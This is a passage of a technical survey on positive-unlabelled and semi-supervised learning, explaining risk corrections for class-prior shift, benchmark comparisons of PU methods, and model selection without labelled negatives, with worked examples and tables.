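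The estimator is called "doubly robust" because its estimate is unbiased if either the labelling rates or the pseudo-labels are right. If every labelled example's pseudo-label is correct, the second term is zero and the rates don't matter. But when labelling depends on the class, probabilities that are right only on average aren't enough. If the classifier gave the true posteriors for all 1,200 examples (44% and 5%) and the user assumed the same labelling rate for both classes, the estimate would be 505 Bs. The labelled set contains far more Bs than those posteriors imply, and the estimator would treat the excess as classifier error.

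### Rewriting the risk

Pseudo-labels work well when the classes form separate clusters. Risk rewriting, the approach behind uPU, does not require this assumption, and labelled negatives allow a more precise version of it.

In the earlier population, 40% of people are ill, and a classifier catches 75% of them with a false alarm rate of 20%, so its true error rate is 22%. Suppose that, by chance, it catches only 70% of the labelled ill patients. The ordinary estimate from labelled data is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 24%. The uPU formula uses the ill sample twice and gives 26%, so it is off by 4 percentage points instead of 2. The mirror image of uPU uses only the labelled healthy people and the unlabelled pool. It gives the correct 22% here, but it would double any error in the healthy sample.

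PNU learning, a 2017 method for two classes, therefore averages the ordinary estimate with one of the other two. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori, 2026) extends it to any number of classes. For each class j, the method estimates the average loss if every example in the population belonged to class j, once from the pool and once from the labelled samples weighted by the class priors. The difference between these two estimates is zero on average, so adding any multiple of it to the ordinary estimate leaves that estimate unbiased. The method chooses the multiple for each class to minimise the variance.

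For two classes and a loss that counts errors, this is no better than PNU learning. For the logistic loss with equal classes and 1,000 unlabelled examples, it lowered the variance by 12% compared with the ordinary estimate, while PNU learning lowered the variance by 5%. Both lower it more when one class has a large share of the population but few labels.

The method's main practical advantage is that it seldom does much harm. On credit default records with 30 labels per class, ordinary training reached 78.6%, the new method 78.9% and pseudo-labelling 66.3%. On handwritten fours and nines, which form clear clusters, pseudo-labelling did best, at 96.5%, compared with 95.6% for the new method and 94.1% for ordinary training.

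The labelled data can have any class proportions, since the formula uses the class priors rather than the label counts. Although the method is called "distribution-free", it still needs the priors, and Hirose and colleagues supplied them in the experiments. If the user entered 50% instead of 40% in the example, the estimate from the labelled samples would be that the classifier flags 47.5% of the pool, when it actually flags 42%. The method would treat the gap as sampling error.

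### Pools that also contain unknown classes

An unlabelled pool may have imbalanced classes and contain classes absent from the labelled data. This resembles open-set label shift, but the aim is to keep examples from the unknown classes from harming training. Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated this setting in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* by giving every known class the same number of labels and adding images from other datasets to an imbalanced pool.

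The method arranges the network's features so that the known classes spread evenly around a central point. A separate output layer measures the evidence for each class, and the uncertainty is K / (K + E), where K is the number of classes and E is the total evidence. With ten classes, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 90. In each batch, the method treats the most uncertain 10% of examples as possible members of unknown classes, leaves them out of pseudo-labelling and pulls their features towards the centre.

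On CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class, the method was 3.25 points more accurate than the best alternative, FixMatch, which addresses neither problem. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from making each known class's features compact, which added 10.5 points with four labels per class, while handling the unknown classes added about 2.6. The fixed 10% is a weakness because the method doesn't estimate how much of the pool is unknown. If half of a batch belonged to unknown classes, at least four-fifths of those examples would get past the filter, and only the confidence threshold would keep them from receiving pseudo-labels.

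## Class-prior shift inside positive-unlabelled benchmarks (from 2022)

The shifted PU risk, DRPU and TCPU all deal with a difference between the training and test populations. They assume that the unlabelled training examples represent the training population. In many experiments this is false, because the usual way of building a PU dataset changes the class proportions of its unlabelled part.

### Labelled positives that leave the pool

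Researchers need the true classes to measure accuracy, so they usually start from a fully labelled dataset and hide most of the labels. In the one-sample setting, the positives that keep their labels leave the unlabelled pool, so the pool's class prior, π_u, is lower than π:

π_u = (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ)

For π = 0.4 and c = 0.5, this gives the 25% from the earlier one-sample example. If c is 0.9, the pool's prior falls to 6%, so labelling more of the positives makes the pool less representative.

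In their 2025 comparison of PU methods, Wang and colleagues call this internal label shift. It affects methods designed for two-sample data, such as uPU, which subtract a share π of positives from the unlabelled loss. Take the earlier classifier that flags 75% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, with 40% of the population ill. In the pool it flags 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 20% = 33.75%. uPU then puts the false alarms at 33.75% − 0.4 × 75% = 3.75% of the population, when they are really 12%. Its estimate of the error rate is 13.75% instead of 22%. In general, the average estimate minus the true risk is

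(π_u − π) × (E₊[ℓ(−g)] − E₋[ℓ(−g)])

Collecting more data does not reduce this error.

A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes which classifier looks best. With unlimited data and a loss that counts errors, the classifier that minimises the biased estimate flags an example as positive when its posterior probability of being positive exceeds 1 / (2 + c(1 − 2π)). This threshold is 47.6% in the example, close to the correct 50%, and exactly 50% when the classes are equally common. It moves further from 50% when positives are rare, falling to 41.7% for π = 0.1 and c = 0.5.

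The damage is larger in training. When nnPU's estimate of the loss on negatives falls below zero, it replaces the estimate with zero. On the one-sample pool, a classifier that flags every ill person and no healthy one has an estimate of 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, so nnPU treats a perfect classifier as overfitted. The estimate reaches zero only when the classifier also flags 20% of healthy people, and up to that point extra false alarms do not raise the loss. In uPU with the logistic loss, the formula subtracts more positives than the pool contains among examples whose posterior is above 1 / (1 + c(1 − π)) (77% here), so raising their scores lowers the estimated risk without limit.

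### Correcting the risk

The correction starts from the actual make-up of the pool. Let p_u(x) be the distribution of features in it. Substituting π_u into the mixture formula and rearranging gives

(1 − π) p₋(x) = (1 − cπ) p_u(x) − (1 − c)π p₊(x)

The left side is what the risk needs for the negatives. With E_pool as the average over the pool, the risk becomes

R = π E₊[ℓ(g)] + (1 − cπ) E_pool[ℓ(−g)] − (1 − c)π E₊[ℓ(−g)]

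For the classifier above, this is 0.4 × 25% + 0.8 × 33.75% − 0.2 × 75% = 22%, the correct error rate. The label frequency c can be calculated from the counts as the labelled share of all examples divided by π.

Wang and colleagues show that the same result follows from uPU if the labelled positives also count as unlabelled examples, because the two sets together are a sample of the whole population. Their algorithm therefore adds each batch of labelled positives to the batch of unlabelled examples before computing the unlabelled loss. It works with any two-sample method. The ratio of labelled to unlabelled examples in each batch matters. The example has one labelled positive for every four unlabelled examples, which makes 40% of the combined data positive, whereas a batch with equal numbers of each would be 62.5% positive.

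KM2 applied to the labelled positives and the unlabelled pool estimates π_u, the share of positives in the pool, which is 0.25 here. A classifier trained with that value suits a population with 25% positives. Adding back the labelled positives, which make up 20% of the whole population, gives a population prior of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

Wang and colleagues write that they are the first to identify this shift in PU learning, but others had already derived the correction. The 2018 weighted risk of Bekker, Robberechts and Davis becomes this formula when every positive has the same propensity score. The shifted PU risk of Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama also gives it, with π_u as the training prior and π as the test prior.

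Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Positive-Unlabeled Learning Framework for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, took that second route. Relation extraction means finding facts in a text, such as which person wrote which book. The number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of people, places and things mentioned, so annotators miss many facts. The training documents had 12.5 marked relations on average, while the more carefully annotated test documents had 34.9. For each type of relation, the paper computes the prior among unmarked pairs as (π − marked share) / (1 − marked share), which equals π_u because the marked share is cπ.

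The paper measures performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and the hit rate. With a large language model as the base, treating unmarked pairs as negatives gave an F1 of 54.5. The non-negative PU risk gave 58.0 without the correction and 59.0 with it. The correction raised precision from 67% to 76% and lowered the hit rate from 51% to 48%, as expected if the uncorrected method allows too many false alarms. It accounts for only about one point of the 14-point improvement the paper reports over an earlier system. Most of the rest came from changes to the loss and the class weights.

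### Seventeen methods on common data

Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU methods on four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNette (photographs of ten easily distinguished things, such as churches and golf balls), USPS (handwritten digits) and Letter (features of printed letters). They made two tasks from each dataset by choosing different classes as positives. On CIFAR-10, the positives were aeroplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks in case 1, and birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks in case 2. They labelled examples under SCAR.

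Wang and colleagues ran the six methods that assume two-sample data with and without the correction. The table gives these methods' accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the one-sample setting. nnPU-GA is the version of nnPU whose training steps partly undo memorisation.

| Method | Case 1, uncorrected | Case 1, corrected | Case 2, uncorrected | Case 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2% | 85.9% | 66.2% | 77.2% |
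| nnPU | 82.0% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| nnPU-GA | 84.3% | 85.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| PUSB | 81.5% | 86.2% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| VPU | 84.9% | 86.4% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| Dist-PU | 81.6% | 87.1% | 73.5% | 72.6% |

The classes were equally common, so the ideal threshold did not move and the gains must come from the effects on training. In case 1, the correction raised nnPU's precision from 77% to 84% but left its AUC almost unchanged, which fits the explanation that clipping allows false positives. For uPU, the correction also improved the ranking, raising AUC from 0.887 to 0.927.

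Wang and colleagues also trained the same methods on two-sample versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The uncorrected methods did worse in the one-sample setting than in the two-sample setting, and their one-sample accuracy fell as the number of labelled positives grew, although more labels should help. The corrected methods sometimes did better in the one-sample setting.

The correction raised accuracy in 42 of 48 comparisons across six methods and eight tasks. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, which is true of the four methods that improved on every task. Five of the six exceptions were with Dist-PU, whose accuracy on one Letter task fell from 77.1% to 67.7%. The other was with nnPU-GA, which lost 0.3 points on one USPS task.

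No method was the most accurate on every task. The next table gives the best one for each, with the corrected versions of uPU and nnPU for comparison. PUbN (2019) can also use a biased sample of negatives, and P³Mix-C (2022) trains on blends of two examples. CVIR is the training procedure of TEDⁿ, and Holistic-PU (2023) tracks how each example's score changes during training.

| Task | Best method | Its accuracy | uPU, corrected | nnPU, corrected |
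|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, case 1 | Dist-PU, corrected | 87.1% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, case 2 | PUSB, corrected | 79.1% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| ImageNette, case 1 | P³Mix-C | 78.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| ImageNette, case 2 | CVIR | 76.6% | 72.6% | 74.4% |
| Letter, case 1 | uPU, corrected | 92.2% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Letter, case 2 | VPU, corrected | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| USPS, case 1 | PUbN | 93.8% | 93.4% | 92.6% |
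| USPS, case 2 | Holistic-PU | 95.2% | 94.7% | 94.3% |

A different method wins each of the eight tasks, but the order at the top is mostly noise, because the winner leads the next method by at most 0.6 points and each result averages only three random splits of the data. Larger differences are more informative. Holistic-PU wins one USPS task but scores 50.2% on case 1 of CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. uPU, from 2015, is within two points of the best method on six tasks but about four points behind on ImageNette.

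On CIFAR-10, the paper reports the same figures for PUSB's AUC and its accuracy. The two are equal when the classes are balanced and AUC is computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, so the AUC figures probably understate how well PUSB ranks examples.

About 40% to 50% of examples were positive in every task, so the benchmark does not cover rare positives. It also does not cover the estimation of π. *PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of labelling conditions, with 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight datasets that vary the sampling scheme, the label frequency and the selection bias. Wang and colleagues object that *PU-Bench* used a validation set with true labels, which someone with real PU data would not have.

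### Choosing a model without labelled negatives

A validation set is data held back from training to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop. Wang and colleagues tried ten settings for each method and saved results every 100 steps over 20,000 training steps, which gives up to 2,000 candidate classifiers for each method on each data split. PU data have no labelled negatives, so validation accuracy, the natural criterion for choosing among these candidates, can't be computed directly.

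Proxy accuracy uses only positives and unlabelled examples:

PA = 2π × (share of labelled positives flagged) + (share of unlabelled examples not flagged)

The unflagged examples are the missed positives and the cleared negatives, so the second share is π × (share of positives missed) + (1 − π) × (share of negatives cleared). Adding the first term of PA gives accuracy + π. Since π is the same for every candidate, the classifier with the highest PA also has the highest accuracy, apart from sampling error. In the example, PA is 0.8 × 75% + 58% = 118%, and subtracting 40% gives the correct accuracy of 78%. With one-sample data, the second share must be calculated over the labelled and unlabelled validation examples together. Using only the unlabelled pool would give an accuracy of 86%.

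A wrong class prior π can change which classifier PA selects. Suppose another classifier catches 85% of ill people and flags 30% of healthy ones, for an accuracy of 76%. PA ranks it above the better classifier if the user sets π above 0.5 instead of at its true value of 0.4.

Proxy AUC needs no class prior. It is the AUC computed with the unlabelled examples as negatives. A random positive beats another random positive half the time, so on average

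proxy AUC = (1 − π_u) × AUC + π_u / 2

In two-sample data, π_u is π. The right side increases with AUC for any π_u, so the same candidate ranks first. Like uPU, both proxies assume SCAR.

The proxy used to choose a classifier has to match the goal. For P³Mix-E, a relative of P³Mix-C, choosing by proxy AUC on case 1 of CIFAR-10 raised the AUC from 0.888 to 0.926. But the chosen classifiers flagged every image, so their accuracy was 50%, compared with 72.7% when choosing by PA. In 13 of 23 comparisons on that task, choosing by proxy AUC led to a higher AUC than choosing by accuracy on true labels.

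Many earlier papers chose their settings with labelled negatives, which can overstate a method's accuracy and helps some methods more than others. On case 1 of CIFAR-10, choosing settings with true labels raised the accuracy of the selected classifier by 0.3 to 2.6 points for 22 of the 23 versions tested. For Holistic-PU, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 81.8%. The ranking of methods can also change. LBE was less accurate than nnPU-GA when settings were chosen by PA (82.7% against 84.3%) and slightly more accurate when they were chosen with true labels (85.0% against 84.9%). A new method with unstable training or many settings therefore gains more from labelled negatives than a simple baseline does. Running uPU and nnPU on one-sample data without correction puts these baselines at a further disadvantage.

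### The proxies when the test class prior differs

Proxy AUC still picks the classifier that ranks best after a class-prior shift, but the threshold has to be set for π′.

PA estimates accuracy at the training prior, so it can pick the wrong classifier. In the example it picks the one with rates of 75% and 20% over the one with rates of 85% and 30%. If 70% of test patients are ill, their accuracies are 76.5% and 80.5%, so PA's choice is four points worse. Replacing the training prior with π′ in the accuracy formula, and estimating the share of negatives cleared by subtraction, gives

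accuracy at π′ = π′ × (positives flagged) + (1 − π′)/(1 − π) × [unlabelled not flagged − π × (positives missed)]

where each item in words is a share. This is one minus the shifted PU risk with a loss that counts errors, and it needs both class priors. A user who has unlabelled test data can instead compute PA on them with π′ in place of π, and then needs only the test prior.

### Labelling that depends on the features

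Under SCAR, removing the labelled positives changes the proportion of positives in the pool but not the distribution of their features. Biased labelling changes both. In the earlier example of mild and severe cases, 100 of the 900 undiagnosed patients are ill, or 11.1%, which matches the formula for π_u with π = 0.2 and an average c of 0.5. But 80 of those 100 have mild symptoms, compared with half of all ill patients. Returning the diagnosed patients to the pool restores the original population, but they are still not a representative sample of ill patients, so the uPU subtraction remains biased.

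Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2025), in *Accounting for Label Shift of Positive Unlabeled Data Under Selection Bias*, study selection bias in labelling together with a change in the class prior over time. Their example is screening for high blood pressure in two consecutive periods. In each period only some of the patients with high blood pressure have been diagnosed, and the aim is to find the undiagnosed ones in the second period. They call this label-shifted augmented PU data, where "augmented" means that the classifier may use the fact that a person has no label. They assume that the distribution of features within each class and the propensity score e(x) stay the same across periods.

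Under these assumptions, the undiagnosed groups in the two periods also differ only by a class-prior shift. The average label frequency c is the same in both, so the labelled shares are cπ and cπ′, and

π′ = π × (labelled share in the second period) / (labelled share in the first)

If 20% of people were ill in the first period and the diagnosed share rises from 10% to 15%, the estimate of π′ is 30%. A standard test for a difference between two proportions can detect the shift without knowing π. Both the estimate and the test fail if the disease stays equally common but doctors diagnose a larger share of ill people. If that share, c, rises from 50% to 75%, the formula still gives 30%, although the true figure is 20%. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk leave the case where propensity scores differ between the two periods to future work.

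They also derive the best decision rule for unlabelled people. Let y(x) be the posterior in the first period and s(x) the probability of a label. Among unlabelled people with features x, the odds of being positive are (y − s) / (1 − y). Without a shift, the classifier should flag a person when these odds exceed 1. After a shift, it should flag a person when

(y − s) / (1 − y) > π(1 − π′) / [(1 − π)π′]

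The threshold doesn't contain c. Removing the labelled positives multiplies the prior odds by 1 − c in both periods, so the factor cancels.

For mild symptoms, y is 62.5% and s is 12.5%, so the odds that an undiagnosed person is ill are 0.5/0.375 = 1.33. For severe symptoms the odds are 2, since 20 of the 30 undiagnosed people are ill. In the first period, the rule flags both groups. If the disease becomes half as common in the second period, the threshold rises to 2.25, so the rule flags neither.

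They tested the approach on digits and photographs, labelling the boldest digits or the reddest images first. They estimated π′ both from the ratio of labelled shares and with EM run on posteriors from a PU method for biased labels. The table gives the mean squared error of both estimates, averaged over five tasks and six values of π′.

| Label frequency | Ratio of labelled shares | EM |
|---|---|---|
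| 10% | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| 30% | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 70% | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.017 |

With few labels, both estimates are poor, since a mean squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

The two versions of the rule that use these estimates averaged within 1.1 points (ratio) and 2.5 points (EM) of the accuracy of the best of the three versions tested. The third, which trains a separate network to predict labels in the second period, trailed by 13.4 points. Biased labelling still reduced accuracy. On threes against fives with no shift, the ratio version scored 83.7% when only the boldest digits had labels and 91.9% under SCAR.

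These scores are balanced accuracy on the unlabelled examples, which is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives correctly classified. The best threshold for that measure is the same at every π′, so it does not reward adapting to a new class prior. The experiment also has no baseline classifier that ignores the shift, so it does not show how much the modified threshold helps.
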